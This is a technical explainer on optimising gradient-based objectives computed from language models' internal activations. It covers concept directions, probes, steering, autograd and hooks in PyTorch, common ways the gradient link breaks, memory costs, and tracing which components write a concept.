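# Gradient objectives on the internal activations of language models

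## Activations, concept directions and the scores computed from them

A language model is a neural network that takes a sequence of text fragments, called tokens, and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower a loss, a number that measures how badly those probabilities fit the text that actually followed. It does this using the gradient of the loss, which is the list of rates at which the loss changes as each weight changes. A loss is usually computed from the output alone, but it can also be computed from activations, the intermediate numbers the network calculates while producing its output. An internal objective is a number computed from activations that an optimiser raises or lowers by following its gradient.

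The free variable, which the optimiser changes, can be the tokens of a prompt, the pixels of an image, a vector added inside the network, the activations themselves or the weights. In every case, before optimising, a researcher picks an internal quantity to represent a concept, such as refusal or truthfulness, and writes a formula for how much of it is present. The optimiser uses only this formula, so whether a higher score means more of the concept depends on the researcher's choice of quantity and formula.

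The technique began with image classifiers. In 2015 engineers at Google released DeepDream, which used gradient ascent to change the pixels of a photograph and increase the activations of a chosen layer. Two years later Chris Olah, Alexander Mordvintsev and Ludwig Schubert published *Feature Visualization* in the online journal Distill. They synthesised images that strongly activate a single neuron, a channel or a direction to learn what it responds to. Plain gradient ascent tended to produce high-frequency noise that activated the neuron but had no recognisable content, so they added constraints that favour natural-looking images. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) count these studies among the foundations of research on the internal mechanisms of neural networks in their survey of that field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*. *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP* (2018)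 applied the idea to text. Words cannot change by small amounts, so one of its methods optimised continuous word vectors and then replaced each with the nearest real word. The paper ranked its methods by how strongly their results activated the target neuron, on the assumption that higher activation is better.

### The residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer looks up a vector of d numbers for each token, the token's embedding, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has two sublayers, attention and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), and each sublayer computes a new vector at every token position and adds it to what is already there. If h_ℓ stands for the vector after layer ℓ, one layer does the following:

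h′ = h_(ℓ−1) + Attn(h_(ℓ−1))

h_ℓ = h′ + MLP(h′)

Unrolling these equations shows that the vector at any layer is the token's embedding plus the output of every attention and MLP sublayer so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. The stream itself does no processing. What one sublayer adds stays in the sum unless a later one adds its negative, and the paper reports hints that some neurons and attention heads do this.

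At each position, attention combines information from that position and all earlier ones, whereas the MLP works on that position alone (*Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, 2025). After the last layer, the model normalises the vector, multiplies it by an "unembedding" matrix with one row per vocabulary item, and converts the resulting numbers into probabilities.

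From here on, an activation means the vector h at one layer and one token position, usually in the residual stream. The readout layer is the layer whose activations enter the internal objective. The vector has hundreds of coordinates in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one. Single coordinates of the residual stream have no special meaning because, as Elhage and colleagues point out, rotating the whole space and the weight matrices to match would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. Researchers therefore look for directions in the residual stream that correspond to concepts.

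### What a concept direction is

The idea that concepts correspond to directions predates transformers. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues found that the difference between the vectors for "king" and "queen" in a small language model roughly equals the difference between those for "man" and "woman", as if one fixed vector stood for gender. The linear representation hypothesis generalises this observation. As Barez and colleagues formulate it, a concept has a direction in activation space, adding that direction shifts behaviour towards the concept, and the projection of an activation onto it (the dot product with the unit-length direction) approximately measures how strongly the concept is present.

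The strong version of the linear representation hypothesis is that every concept a network uses has a direction in its activations, and it is probably false. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, list counterexamples: GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in a circle, and several models place the numbers they use in two-digit addition on a spiral. No single direction captures position on a circle. For example, a direction that points at Wednesday gives Tuesday and Thursday the same projection. The weak version is only that some concepts have directions. It is well supported, but Lee and colleagues complain that it is almost impossible to refute. They want every claim tied to a particular model, layer, feature and dataset, and *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) likewise treats the hypothesis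 as a family of different claims. The choice of feature alone can determine whether a concept appears to be linearly represented. Linear classifiers trained on a small transformer that plays the board game Othello were 62–75% accurate at predicting whether a square held a black or a white stone, but 99% accurate at predicting whether it held the current player's stone or the opponent's.

Researchers estimate a concept direction in several ways, three of which recur in the work on internal objectives.

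The simplest way to compute a concept direction is a difference of means. One collects texts that show the concept and texts that do not, and records the activation for each at the same layer. Subtracting the average of the second group from the average of the first cancels whatever the two groups have in common.

A probe is a small classifier trained to tell the two groups apart from their activations. A logistic probe computes the logit w·h + b from an activation h and converts it into a probability. Its weight vector w, which is perpendicular to the boundary between the groups, serves as the concept direction.

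A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a large dictionary of vectors without labels and rebuilds each activation as a weighted sum of only a few of them. Each dictionary entry, or latent, has an encoder vector, which determines how active the latent is for a given h, and a decoder vector, which the SAE adds to the reconstruction in proportion to that activity. Researchers usually use the decoder vector as the concept direction. A well-known example is a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge that Anthropic's researchers found in Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024. Increasing its activity made the model write more about the bridge.

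### Why a good classifier can point elsewhere

Suppose activations have only two coordinates, and a concept adds 1 to the first and nothing to the second. Both coordinates also vary for unrelated reasons, with variance 1 each and a correlation of 0.9. The difference of means is (1, 0), which is exactly how the concept moves the activation. It is a mediocre detector because the unrelated variation along the first coordinate is as large as the concept's effect. The second coordinate has almost the same noise but is unaffected by the concept, so subtracting 0.9 times the second coordinate from the first cancels most of the noise and keeps the concept's full effect. The best linear classifier therefore has weights proportional to (1, −0.9). If the noise is Gaussian, this classifier scores a random example with the concept above a random example without it about 95% of the time, compared with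 76% for the difference of means, but its direction is 42 degrees away from the one along which the concept varies.

Fisher's discriminant is the best linear classifier for two Gaussian classes that share a covariance Σ. Its weights are Σ⁻¹Δμ, where Δμ is the difference between the class means. Statisticians who work on brain imaging distinguish the filter, the weights that best extract a signal, from the pattern, the way the signal appears in the data. A probe gives a filter, whereas a difference of means gives a pattern.

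In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) compared estimated concept directions with the true direction in image classifiers, where they could insert a concept artificially, such as a timestamp printed on a photograph of a skin lesion. They obtained the true direction from pairs of images with and without the concept. Across all 13 convolutional layers of one network and three datasets, the difference of means aligned better with the true direction than the weights of a linear classifier did, although the weights separated the classes better. Rescaling the features changed the classifier's direction but didn't affect how well the difference of means aligned with the true direction.

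The most direct evidence on language models comes from Sadeghi and Becker's *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026). They tested a continuous family of directions, running from a regularised Fisher discriminant to the difference of means, both as detectors and as vectors to add to the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B. They compared directions at an equal side effect, measured as the shift in next-token probabilities on neutral sentences, so that no direction could score better just by disturbing the model more. For truthfulness and sentiment, the best detectors ranked held-out examples correctly 96–98% of the time, compared with 60–89% for the difference of means. In all six combinations of model and concept, the directions that best changed behaviour lay closer to the difference of means. The best detector moved the model's answers only 21–64% as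 much as the difference of means did on truthfulness, but did about as well on sentiment.

Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, give a theoretical reason to prefer the difference of means. Given pairs of activations h₊ and h₋ with and without a behaviour, they find the constant vector v that, when added to every h₋, brings it closest to its partner, by minimising the average of ‖h₊ − h₋ − v‖². The gradient with respect to v is −2 times the average of (h₊ − h₋ − v), which is zero when v is the mean difference. This theorem covers only the match between activations, but they also tested behaviour. In multiple-choice tests of seven behaviours, using one small, old model (a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model) steered at one layer, the mean difference gave the highest accuracy on all seven. On refusal, for example, it reached 90%, against 80% for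 a classifier's weights and 64% for the first principal component of the differences.

The methods sometimes agree. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports an average cosine similarity of 0.99 between the classifier's direction and the mean difference for compassion in a Llama model, but 0.80 for honesty in a Qwen model, where the two classes overlap more. The choice of method therefore matters most for the concepts that are hardest to separate. Even when classes separate cleanly, more than one direction can separate them. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) found that three estimation methods gave geometrically distinct directions, all of which separated the classes cleanly.

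A stricter test is whether the model uses the direction at all. In an Alignment Forum post for the auditing organisation SaferAI, Fabien ran the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J on pairs of sentences such as "but her favorite color is" and "but his favorite color is", and swapped only the component of the activation along a candidate gender direction. If the direction carried the information about gender, the predictions should have swapped too, but with ordinary probe directions they mostly did not. He then optimised the direction by gradient descent on the success of the swap and found a better one, which also worked on French sentences. He later grew less confident in the method because it did much worse on automatically generated pairs, where mean differences worked reasonably well, and because removing his gender direction did not consistently reduce bias on standard benchmarks.

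### Steering, and the two roles of an activation

Steering replaces an activation h with h + αv during the forward pass, where v is a steering vector and α a strength, so every later layer computes from the altered value. Steering often adds the same vector at every token the model generates. The right strength varies greatly between models. At the layers that Sadeghi and Becker studied, the average variance per coordinate within a class was about 0.01 in the Llama model and between 4,000 and 7,000 in Gemma, so they scaled the added vector by the length of the activation it was added to.

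The effect of steering varies widely around its average. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested difference-of-means vectors on 36 behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat. Steering was more reliable when the individual differences h₊ − h₋ pointed in similar directions, and when the two groups of activations were further apart along the mean difference. Both suggest that one straight line describes the behaviour well. Seven ways of phrasing the training prompts produced vectors with different directions but similar overall performance, which is another reason not to speak of *the* direction for a concept.

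Steering changes an activation, and the researcher judges the result by the text the model produces. Most internal objectives instead compute a score from an activation and change something else to improve that score. For example, *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (2026) takes the activation of a word such as "Jupiter" at some layer of a vision-language model, then optimises the pixels of an image until the image's activation at that layer has a high cosine similarity with the word's. A researcher can also optimise a vector that is added to one activation and compute the score from activations at later layers.

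An internal objective uses a detection formula as an optimisation target, so it needs a direction that works both for detecting the concept and for changing it. Validating a direction only on naturally occurring text shows how well it sorts the activations the model already produces, but the optimiser will produce others. In the two-coordinate example, lowering the second coordinate raises the best classifier's score without adding any of the concept.

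### Four scores and their gradients

The concept direction v has unit length. The gradient of a score with respect to the activation h points in the direction that increases the score fastest. The chain rule then gives the gradient with respect to the free variable.

The **projection** score is v·h, and its gradient with respect to h is v for every h. One step of gradient ascent directly on h gives h + αv, which is steering by addition. The score has no upper limit, so the optimiser never reaches a maximum.

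**Cosine similarity.** The score is cos(h, v) = v·h/‖h‖, which runs from −1 to 1. Differentiating the quotient gives

(v − cos(h, v)·h/‖h‖)/‖h‖.

The gradient of the cosine with respect to h is orthogonal to h, so a small step along it turns the activation but, to first order, doesn't change its length. The gradient's norm is √(1 − cos²)/‖h‖, which shrinks as the activation gets longer and as it aligns with v.

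**Squared distance.** The score is ‖h − t‖² for some target activation t, and the optimiser lowers it. The gradient is 2(h − t), so each step moves h straight towards t. The score expands to ‖h‖² − 2t·h + ‖t‖², so lowering it favours a larger dot product with t and a shorter h.

**A probe's logit** is w·h + b, and its gradient with respect to h is w. Up to scale and offset, the logit is a projection of h onto w, so it also has no upper limit. The direction w includes whatever the probe learned about cancelling noise. Using log p instead, where p is the probe's probability, multiplies the gradient by 1 − p, so the gradient shrinks towards zero as p approaches 1. An SAE latent behaves much like a logit while it is active, with its encoder vector as the gradient. In the common design where the latent's value cannot fall below zero, the gradient is zero while the latent is off, so it does not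 show the optimiser how to switch the latent on.

If the activation is h = (3, 4) and the concept direction is v = (1, 0), then h has length 5, its projection onto v is 3, and its cosine with v is 3/5 = 0.6. The gradient of the cosine with respect to h is (0.128, −0.096), so a small step along it raises the first coordinate and lowers the second. The table shows how three changes affect the scores, with (6, 4) as the target for the squared distance.

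| Activation | Length | Projection | Cosine | Squared distance to (6, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4), the starting point | 5 | 3 | 0.60 | 9 |
| (6, 8), everything doubled | 10 | 6 | 0.60 | 16 |
| (6, 4), moved by 3 along v | 7.2 | 6 | 0.83 | 0 |
| (3, 1), second coordinate cut | 3.2 | 3 | 0.95 | 18 |

Doubling h doubles the projection from 3 to 6 and leaves the cosine at 0.6. Everything in the activation has grown in proportion, but the projection alone doesn't distinguish this from a real move along v. The cosine avoids this problem, but it rises to 0.95 when the rest of the activation shrinks and the component along v stays at 3. An optimiser can therefore raise the cosine by deleting whatever else the model was representing. Reporting both scores makes both kinds of change visible. The squared distance penalises both in this example, but it requires a target that fixes every coordinate,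 including those unrelated to the concept.

### Position, centring and normalisation

Each activation belongs to a token position, so the definition of a score must include which positions it covers. Information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones. If the free variable is the tenth token and the objective scores the fifth position, the gradient is exactly zero. Sadeghi and Becker took activations at the last token of each text, which the whole text can influence. This separated their classes better than taking the maximum score over all tokens, for both concepts and all three models. A score can also average over positions, but a single position with a very large projection can then determine almost all of it. A direction estimated at final tokens may also mean something different in the middle of a sentence.

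Centring means subtracting a baseline, usually the average activation over ordinary text, before computing the score. It shifts every projection by the same constant and leaves the gradient unchanged. With a cosine, centring can change both the value and the gradient, because the score then measures the direction of the activation's deviation from the baseline and ignores its size. Suppose the baseline is (2, 4). The activation (3, 4) differs from it by (1, 0), which points in the same direction as v, so centring raises the cosine from 0.6 to 1. The activation (2.01, 4) also has a centred cosine of 1, although its deviation is only a hundredth as large.

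Layer normalisation determines how the length of an activation affects the rest of the model. In most current models, each sublayer first rescales its input to a standard size, and the original version of layer normalisation also subtracts the mean of the coordinates. If h doubles, the next sublayer's normalised input stays the same, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, so the sublayer adds the same vector Δ. The residual stream still carries the doubled h, so the sum is 2h + Δ instead of h + Δ, and the contributions of later layers count for relatively less. No later layer adds to the final activation, and the model normalises it before multiplying by the unembedding matrix, as *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) describes. Doubling the final activation therefore doubles its projection onto every direction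 but does not change any next-token probability.

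## How an internal activation stays connected to the gradient

The gradients in the previous section are taken with respect to the activation h, but the optimiser usually changes something earlier, such as an input embedding or a weight. To compute the gradient for that earlier variable, software has to work backwards through every operation between it and h, which is possible only if the software recorded those operations while the model was running.

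Most research on internal objectives uses PyTorch, a deep-learning library. Its autograd component keeps this record, called the autograd graph. An activation is gradient-connected if the graph links it to the free variable. PyTorch normally raises an error if nothing links them, but if one of several paths is missing from the graph, it returns a wrong gradient without warning.

### The chain rule, run backwards

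Let g_ℓ stand for the gradient of the score with respect to the activation h_ℓ. At the readout layer L, a projection score gives g_L = v. One layer further back, the chain rule gives

g_(ℓ−1) = J_ℓᵀ g_ℓ,

where J_ℓ is the Jacobian of layer ℓ, the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the rate at which coordinate i of h_ℓ changes with coordinate j of h_(ℓ−1). Repeating the step carries the gradient back to the free variable. Each step is a vector–Jacobian product, because it multiplies a vector by a Jacobian.

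Autograd has a rule for each basic operation that turns the gradient at its output directly into the gradient at its input. For a matrix multiplication y = Wx, the rule is to multiply the output gradient by Wᵀ, which takes as many multiplications as the forward step. Autograd therefore never has to build the Jacobian, which for a single layer would have about 70 trillion entries in a model with 4,096 coordinates per activation and a text of 2,048 tokens.

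PyTorch's *Autograd mechanics* explains that PyTorch builds the graph during the forward pass, adding a node with the matching backward rule as it computes each result. Some rules need values from the forward pass, so the node saves them. For example, squaring saves x because the derivative of x² is 2x. The backward pass visits the nodes in reverse order. PyTorch builds a new graph on every forward pass, so a program can change the prompt, the readout layer or the formula between steps.

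One backward pass gives the gradient of one number, so computing the full Jacobian of a 4,096-coordinate activation takes 4,096 backward passes, one per coordinate. A Jacobian–vector product gives the effect of a small change in one chosen input direction on all the outputs. PyTorch's *Automatic differentiation package* (2016) has functions for both operations. Some methods for learning steering vectors use power iteration, which alternates between Jacobian–vector products and backward passes.

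### A worked example

Take a residual stream with two coordinates and one MLP sublayer:

h₁ = h₀ + ReLU(A·h₀), with h₀ = (1, 2), A = [[1, 0], [1, −1]] and v = (0.6, 0.8).

ReLU keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Here A·h₀ = (1, −1), so the MLP outputs (1, 0), h₁ is (2, 2), and the score v·h₁ is 2.8.

1. The gradient at h₁ is v, or (0.6, 0.8).
2. Addition passes the same gradient to both of its inputs, so h₀ receives (0.6, 0.8) along the direct route and the MLP's output receives (0.6, 0.8) too.
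3. ReLU passes the first coordinate on and blocks the second, whose input was negative. That leaves (0.6, 0).
4. Multiplying by Aᵀ gives (0.6, 0), the MLP's contribution at h₀.
5. The two contributions add up to (1.2, 0.8).

A step of 0.1 times this gradient moves h₀ to (1.12, 2.08) and h₁ to (2.24, 2.08), and the score rises to 3.008. The gain of 0.208 is exactly what the gradient predicts (0.1 times its squared length), because the first ReLU unit stays on and the second stays off. A step of 5 times the gradient switches the second unit on, and the score rises to 14.0 instead of the predicted 13.2.

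Suppose the code detaches the MLP's output, which keeps its value but cuts it out of the graph. The score is still 2.8, but steps 3 and 4 disappear, and the gradient at h₀ is only (0.6, 0.8). Based on the cut graph, the expected gain from a step of 0.1 times this gradient is 0.1. The true gain is 0.136 because the real model still has its MLP. A step of the same length along the full gradient raises the score by 0.144.

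The cut gradient therefore gives the wrong size and direction for the best change. Following it still raised the score, so an optimiser using it would appear to work. In a deep model the error can be much larger. The residual stream provides a direct route past every sublayer, so a program that detached all the sublayers would still return a gradient. That gradient would be v at every layer, as if the sublayers did nothing.

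### Later layers and frozen weights

Layers after the readout layer use h_L as input, but nothing they compute enters the score, so their weights receive no gradient. PyTorch leaves their gradient field at None instead of filling it with zeros. A zero gradient means that the tensor is in the graph but that part of it doesn't affect the score, as with the embeddings of tokens after the scored position.

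A program can therefore stop the model at layer L, which saves time on both the forward and backward passes. *NNsight Best Practices*, a guide for nnterp, a library that gives many models the same layer names, describes the speed-up as often 2 to 5 times when an analysis needs only intermediate layers. But an objective that adds an ordinary output loss to the internal score requires running the whole model.

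Freezing a weight tells autograd not to compute a gradient for it. In the example, the gradient still went through A even though A was frozen, because step 4 uses A's value, not its gradient. If A had been trainable, the same backward pass would also have produced a gradient for A of [[0.6, 1.2], [0, 0]].

PyTorch records an operation if at least one of its inputs requires a gradient. With a frozen model and a trainable input embedding, it therefore records every operation that depends on the embedding. The page of PyTorch's documentation that gives this rule can mislead, because it also says that the forward pass doesn't record computations that use frozen parameters (those with requires_grad set to False). That is true only when no other input requires a gradient.

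### Leaves and stored gradients

A tensor is PyTorch's name for an array of numbers. A leaf tensor is one that did not come out of a recorded operation, such as a weight or an embedding that the program has just created. Activations inside the model are normally non-leaf tensors. The example in code is:

```python
h0 = torch.tensor([1., 2.], requires_grad=True)   # leaf, free variable
A  = torch.tensor([[1., 0.], [1., -1.]])          # leaf, frozen
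v  = torch.tensor([0.6, 0.8])

h1 = h0 + torch.relu(A @ h0)                      # non-leaf
h1.retain_grad()
(v @ h1).backward()

h0.grad    # (1.2, 0.8)
h1.grad    # (0.6, 0.8)
A.grad     # None
```

Adding `.detach()` after the ReLU changes `h0.grad` to (0.6, 0.8).

The flag `requires_grad` defaults to False for new tensors and to True for a model's parameters. If every weight is frozen and the input is a list of token numbers, nothing requires a gradient, so PyTorch records nothing and `backward()` fails with the error "does not require grad and does not have a grad_fn". Making the free variable a leaf tensor with `requires_grad=True` before the forward pass fixes this.

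Calling `backward()` stores gradients only in leaves that require them. Silver's *Understanding requires_grad, retain_grad, Leaf, and Non-leaf Tensors* explains that autograd also computes the gradients of the activations in between, but does not store them, on the assumption that they won't be needed afterwards. Calling `retain_grad()` on an activation before the backward pass makes PyTorch store its gradient. Gradients flow through the activation whether or not `retain_grad()` is called.

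Each backward pass adds its gradients to those already stored, so an optimisation loop has to clear the stored gradients at every step. Otherwise, each step will follow the sum of all gradients so far. The function `torch.autograd.grad(score, x)` returns the gradient with respect to x without changing the stored gradients, which is convenient when x is the only free variable.

PyTorch frees the graph's saved values after a backward pass, so a second backward pass through the same graph fails. Passing `retain_graph=True` to the first call keeps them, so that you can, for example, compute separate gradients for two concept directions from a single forward pass.

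### Capturing activations with hooks

A model's code normally returns only its output. A hook is a function that PyTorch calls whenever a chosen part of the model finishes running, and it receives that part's output. If the hook stores the output without copying or detaching it, the stored tensor is the same activation the model goes on to use, and it keeps the record of the operations that produced it.

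The following plain PyTorch code captures the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream at layer L, using the module names of Llama models in Hugging Face Transformers. The input embeddings are the free variable.

```python
acts = {}

def save(name):
    def hook(module, args, output):
        acts[name] = output[0] if isinstance(output, tuple) else output
    return hook

layer = model.model.layers[L]
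handles = [layer.self_attn.register_forward_hook(save("attn")),
           layer.mlp.register_forward_hook(save("mlp")),
           layer.register_forward_hook(save("resid"))]

model.requires_grad_(False)                        # freeze the weights
x = model.get_input_embeddings()(ids).detach().requires_grad_(True)
model(inputs_embeds=x)

score = acts["resid"][0, -1] @ v                   # last token
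grad, = torch.autograd.grad(score, x)              # same shape as x
for h in handles:
    h.remove()
```

The call to `detach()` is deliberate here, as it makes the embeddings a new leaf tensor that the optimiser can change. Some architectures, such as Gemma 2 and 3, normalise the output of each attention or MLP module before adding it to the residual stream, so the module's direct output is not the vector that the model adds.

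A second kind of hook, the backward hook, runs during the backward pass and receives a gradient. PyTorch's *Visualizing Gradients* uses a forward hook to attach a backward hook to each layer's output, in preference to `retain_grad()`. A backward hook can also change the gradient as it propagates, in which case the optimiser no longer follows the true gradient of the score.

TransformerLens is a library for research on model internals that gives every hook position a fixed name. This code adds a trainable vector after block 2 and captures the same three outputs at block 8:

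```python
delta = torch.zeros(768, requires_grad=True)       # GPT-2 small
acts = {}

def add(t, hook):
    return t + delta

def keep(t, hook):
    acts[hook.name] = t

bridge.run_with_hooks(prompt, fwd_hooks=[
    ("blocks.2.hook_out", add),
    ("blocks.8.attn.hook_out", keep),
    ("blocks.8.mlp.hook_out", keep),
    ("blocks.8.hook_out", keep)])

score = acts["blocks.8.hook_out"][0, -1] @ v
grad, = torch.autograd.grad(score, delta)
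```

If a hook returns a tensor, that tensor replaces the activation; otherwise the activation is unchanged. TransformerLens now uses TransformerBridge as its default interface. According to *The Hook System* in the TransformerLens documentation, TransformerBridge has a compatibility mode that accepts hook names from the older HookedTransformer, such as `blocks.8.hook_resid_post`.

NNsight lets the researcher write the intervention as ordinary code inside a tracing block. With the names that nnterp adds to it, the gradient of a score at layer 8 with respect to the residual stream after layer 2 is:

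```python
with model.trace(prompt):
    early = model.layers_output[2]
    attn  = model.attentions_output[8].save()
    mlp   = model.mlps_output[8].save()
    resid = model.layers_output[8]
    score = resid[0, -1] @ v
    with score.backward():
        grad = early.grad.save()
```

The code has to access activations in the order the model computes them, so accessing layer 2 after layer 8 fails. It also has to read gradients inside the `backward()` block.

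### What breaks the link

**Detached caches.** Researchers often run a model once and store its activations for later analysis, usually as detached copies to save memory. These copies are fine for estimating a concept direction, but gradients can't flow from a score computed on them back to the prompt. To check whether a tensor cached by TransformerLens's `run_with_cache` is still connected, one can inspect its `grad_fn` attribute, which is None if the tensor has no history. The hooks above make this check unnecessary.

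The key–value cache can cause the same problem. It stores what attention needs from earlier tokens so that the model doesn't recompute it. If a program computes the cache for a prompt without gradients and then runs only the next token with gradients on, the prompt's contribution enters the computation as a constant.

Detaching is sometimes correct, such as when the score measures the distance to a target activation from another forward pass. The target should then be detached, because otherwise the optimiser may lower the distance by moving the target.

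**no_grad and inference mode.** Inside a `torch.no_grad()` block, PyTorch does not record operations in the graph, even for tensors with `requires_grad=True`. Optimisers use it for the parameter update, which should not become part of the graph. Notebooks on model internals often switch gradients off for the whole session with `torch.set_grad_enabled(False)`. Hugging Face's `generate` method also runs without gradients, so a hook that captures activations during generation gets tensors that are disconnected from the graph.

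Inference mode is a faster, stricter version of `no_grad`. A PyTorch forum answer, *PyTorch `torch.no_grad` vs `torch.inference_mode`*, contrasts the two in code. A tensor from a `no_grad` block has lost its history, but it can still become a new free variable if the program later sets its `requires_grad` flag. Setting the flag on a tensor from inference mode raises an error. `model.eval()` leaves gradients flowing and changes only how certain layers behave, such as dropout, which randomly zeroes values in training.

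**In-place edits** overwrite a tensor instead of creating a new one. For example, TransformerLens recommends removing an attention head by setting its output to zero with `t[:, :, 3, :] = 0`. An in-place edit is harmless if the backward pass doesn't need the old values. Addition saves neither of its inputs, but the exponential function saves its result, so editing that result afterwards would corrupt the gradient. To prevent this, PyTorch keeps a version counter on every tensor that goes up with each in-place edit. If the counter has changed since an operation saved the tensor, the backward pass stops with an error. PyTorch guarantees that in-place code which raises no error gives correct gradients, but writing through a tensor's older `.data` attribute bypasses the check. A hook that returns a new tensor, such as `t * mask`, avoids the problem.

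**Stale activations**, stored from an earlier forward pass, can cause confusing errors. In the PyTorch forum thread *Can gradients be computed on tensors obtained from a foward hook?*, a user was fine-tuning a vision model with a loss on hooked outputs. PyTorch raised an error about a second backward pass through the same graph, and the message suggested `retain_graph=True`. That setting led to a different error, about an in-place edit, because a weight matrix was at version 2 instead of the expected version 1. The hook had been appending each output to a list, and the loss always used the first item, which came from the first forward pass. By then PyTorch had freed that graph, and the optimiser had changed the weights in place. Setting `retain_graph=True` had only hidden the first error, and the user fixed the problem by overwriting the stored activation on every forward pass.

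**Sampling tokens.** A token enters the model as an integer, and autograd supports only floating-point and complex tensors, so gradients stop at the token's embedding. Methods that search for prompts therefore use the gradient at the embedding as a hint for which token to try next.

The same gap occurs in generated text. Suppose a steering vector acts on a model while it writes 50 tokens, and the score depends on the activation at the last one. The program can run the finished text back through the model in a single pass with gradients on, and attention then carries the gradient from the last position to all earlier ones. This gradient includes the vector's effect on the activations for this particular text but omits its effect on which words the model chose, and that effect may well be larger.

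**Inference engines.** Companies and researchers usually serve models with software such as vLLM, which runs in inference mode and replaces attention and other operations with specialised code. PyTorch can differentiate a custom operation only if someone supplies its backward rule, which an engine built only to generate text doesn't need. A researcher can generate text with the fast engine and then run it through the ordinary PyTorch version of the model to get gradients. The activations will not match exactly, because there are small numerical differences between the two implementations.

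A partial cut in the graph raises no error, so the best way to test the link is to change the free variable slightly along its gradient, run the full model again and compare the actual gain with the predicted one. In the worked example, the detached graph predicts a gain of 0.1 and the model gives 0.136, which shows that the graph is missing a route. PyTorch's `gradcheck` automates this comparison for single functions. The test needs adequate precision, because rounding can hide a small gain. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, the representable numbers near 2.8 are about 0.016 apart.

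### Memory

A model that only generates text can discard each layer's intermediate results once the next layer has used them. When gradients are needed, the autograd graph keeps these results until the backward pass. PyTorch's *Hooks for autograd saved tensors* gives the example of a program that squares x three times in a row. Without gradients, only x and the final result stay in memory, but the graph also keeps the two squares in between.

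The cost for a language model follows from its dimensions. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, activations of 4,096 numbers and an MLP that is 14,336 wide. For each token, the backward pass through one layer needs roughly these saved values:

- the inputs to the two normalisation steps, the queries and the attention result (4 × 4,096 numbers), and the keys and values (2,048 together)
- three vectors inside the MLP (3 × 14,336).

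That makes 61,440 numbers per token in each layer, or 123 kilobytes at two bytes each. Over 32 layers and 2,048 tokens, these numbers take up about 8 gigabytes, on top of 16 gigabytes for the weights. Training the weights would also require storing any matrix multiplication inputs not already in the list, about 3 gigabytes more, and the weights' gradients, another 16 gigabytes.

The estimate assumes an attention implementation that recomputes the table of attention weights during the backward pass. A simple implementation stores the table, which adds 8.6 gigabytes for this text with 32 heads. Doubling the text's length would quadruple the added memory.

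Only layers between the free variable and the readout layer need saved values, so the choice of both has a large effect on memory:

| Free variable | Readout after layer | Saved values |
|---|---|---|
| All weights | 32 | 11 GB |
| Input embeddings | 32 | 8 GB |
| Input embeddings | 16 | 4 GB |
| Vector added after layer 10 | 16 | 1.5 GB |
| Input embeddings, with checkpointing | 32 | 0.8 GB |

Gradient checkpointing saves memory by recomputing intermediate values instead of storing them all. The forward pass keeps only the input to each layer, about 0.5 gigabytes here. When the backward pass reaches a layer, the program runs that layer forward again from its saved input, computes the gradient and discards the intermediate values, so it never holds more than one layer's worth, another 0.25 gigabytes. With frozen weights, a backward pass takes about as much computation as a forward pass, so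 the extra forward pass increases the total by about half.

Checkpointing runs each layer a second time during the backward pass, which triggers its forward hooks again, so a hook that appends to a list will store everything twice. PyTorch's older variant, `use_reentrant=True`, also does the first run without tracking gradients. A hook on a sublayer then captures a disconnected activation, even though the layer's final output is connected. With the newer variant, `use_reentrant=False`, the captured activation stays connected.

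Another option is to move saved values to the computer's main memory and fetch them back when the backward pass needs them. According to PyTorch, this cut the GPU memory for a large image classifier from 48 to 5 gigabytes but made the model six times slower. For most internal objectives, shortening the text, reading an earlier layer or using checkpointing saves memory with less slowdown.

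## Tracing which parts of a model write a concept

Researchers can use the gradient of an internal objective to find which attention and MLP sublayers put a concept into the residual stream. This doesn't require changing the model or its input.

An older method uses similar gradients to follow a concept forwards, to the output. Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), which measures, for example, how sensitive an image classifier's prediction of "zebra" is to stripes. The concept direction v is the weight vector of a probe that separates striped images from others at a chosen layer. For each zebra image, with activation h at that layer, one then computes

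S = ∇f(h) · v,

where f(h) is the score that the rest of the network gives to "zebra". S is the rate at which this score rises as the activation moves along v. The TCAV score is the fraction of zebra images with a positive S, so it is 0.8 if 80 out of 100 images have one. *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (2021), a paper on adversarial attacks against such tools, averages S instead, which lets a few images with large derivatives dominate. Any direction has some derivative, so the paper also computes the score for random images and uses a t-test to check that the concept's score differs from theirs. Because v comes from a classifier, S includes the network's response to whatever the classifier uses to cancel noise.

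### Direct and indirect contributions

To find where a concept comes from, one can score the concept by the projection s = v·h_L at one token position of the readout layer L. One then takes the gradient of s with respect to the output of each earlier sublayer.

Part of the answer needs no gradient. The activation h_L is the token's embedding e plus the outputs o_c of all the sublayers so far at that position, so

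s = v·e + Σ v·o_c.

The term v·o_c is the direct contribution of component c, and these terms add up exactly to the score. An attention sublayer's output is a sum over its heads, so each head has its own direct contribution. A cosine score does not split up this way, because it divides by the activation's length, which every component affects.

A component's direct contribution leaves out its effects through later components. Suppose an MLP at the token "Eiffel" writes information about Paris, and a later attention head copies it to the end of the sentence, where the researcher computes the score. The decomposition attributes the whole effect to the head, because the MLP's output is not in the sum at the scored position. A component at the scored position can also have zero direct contribution if it writes a vector orthogonal to v that a later MLP converts into v.

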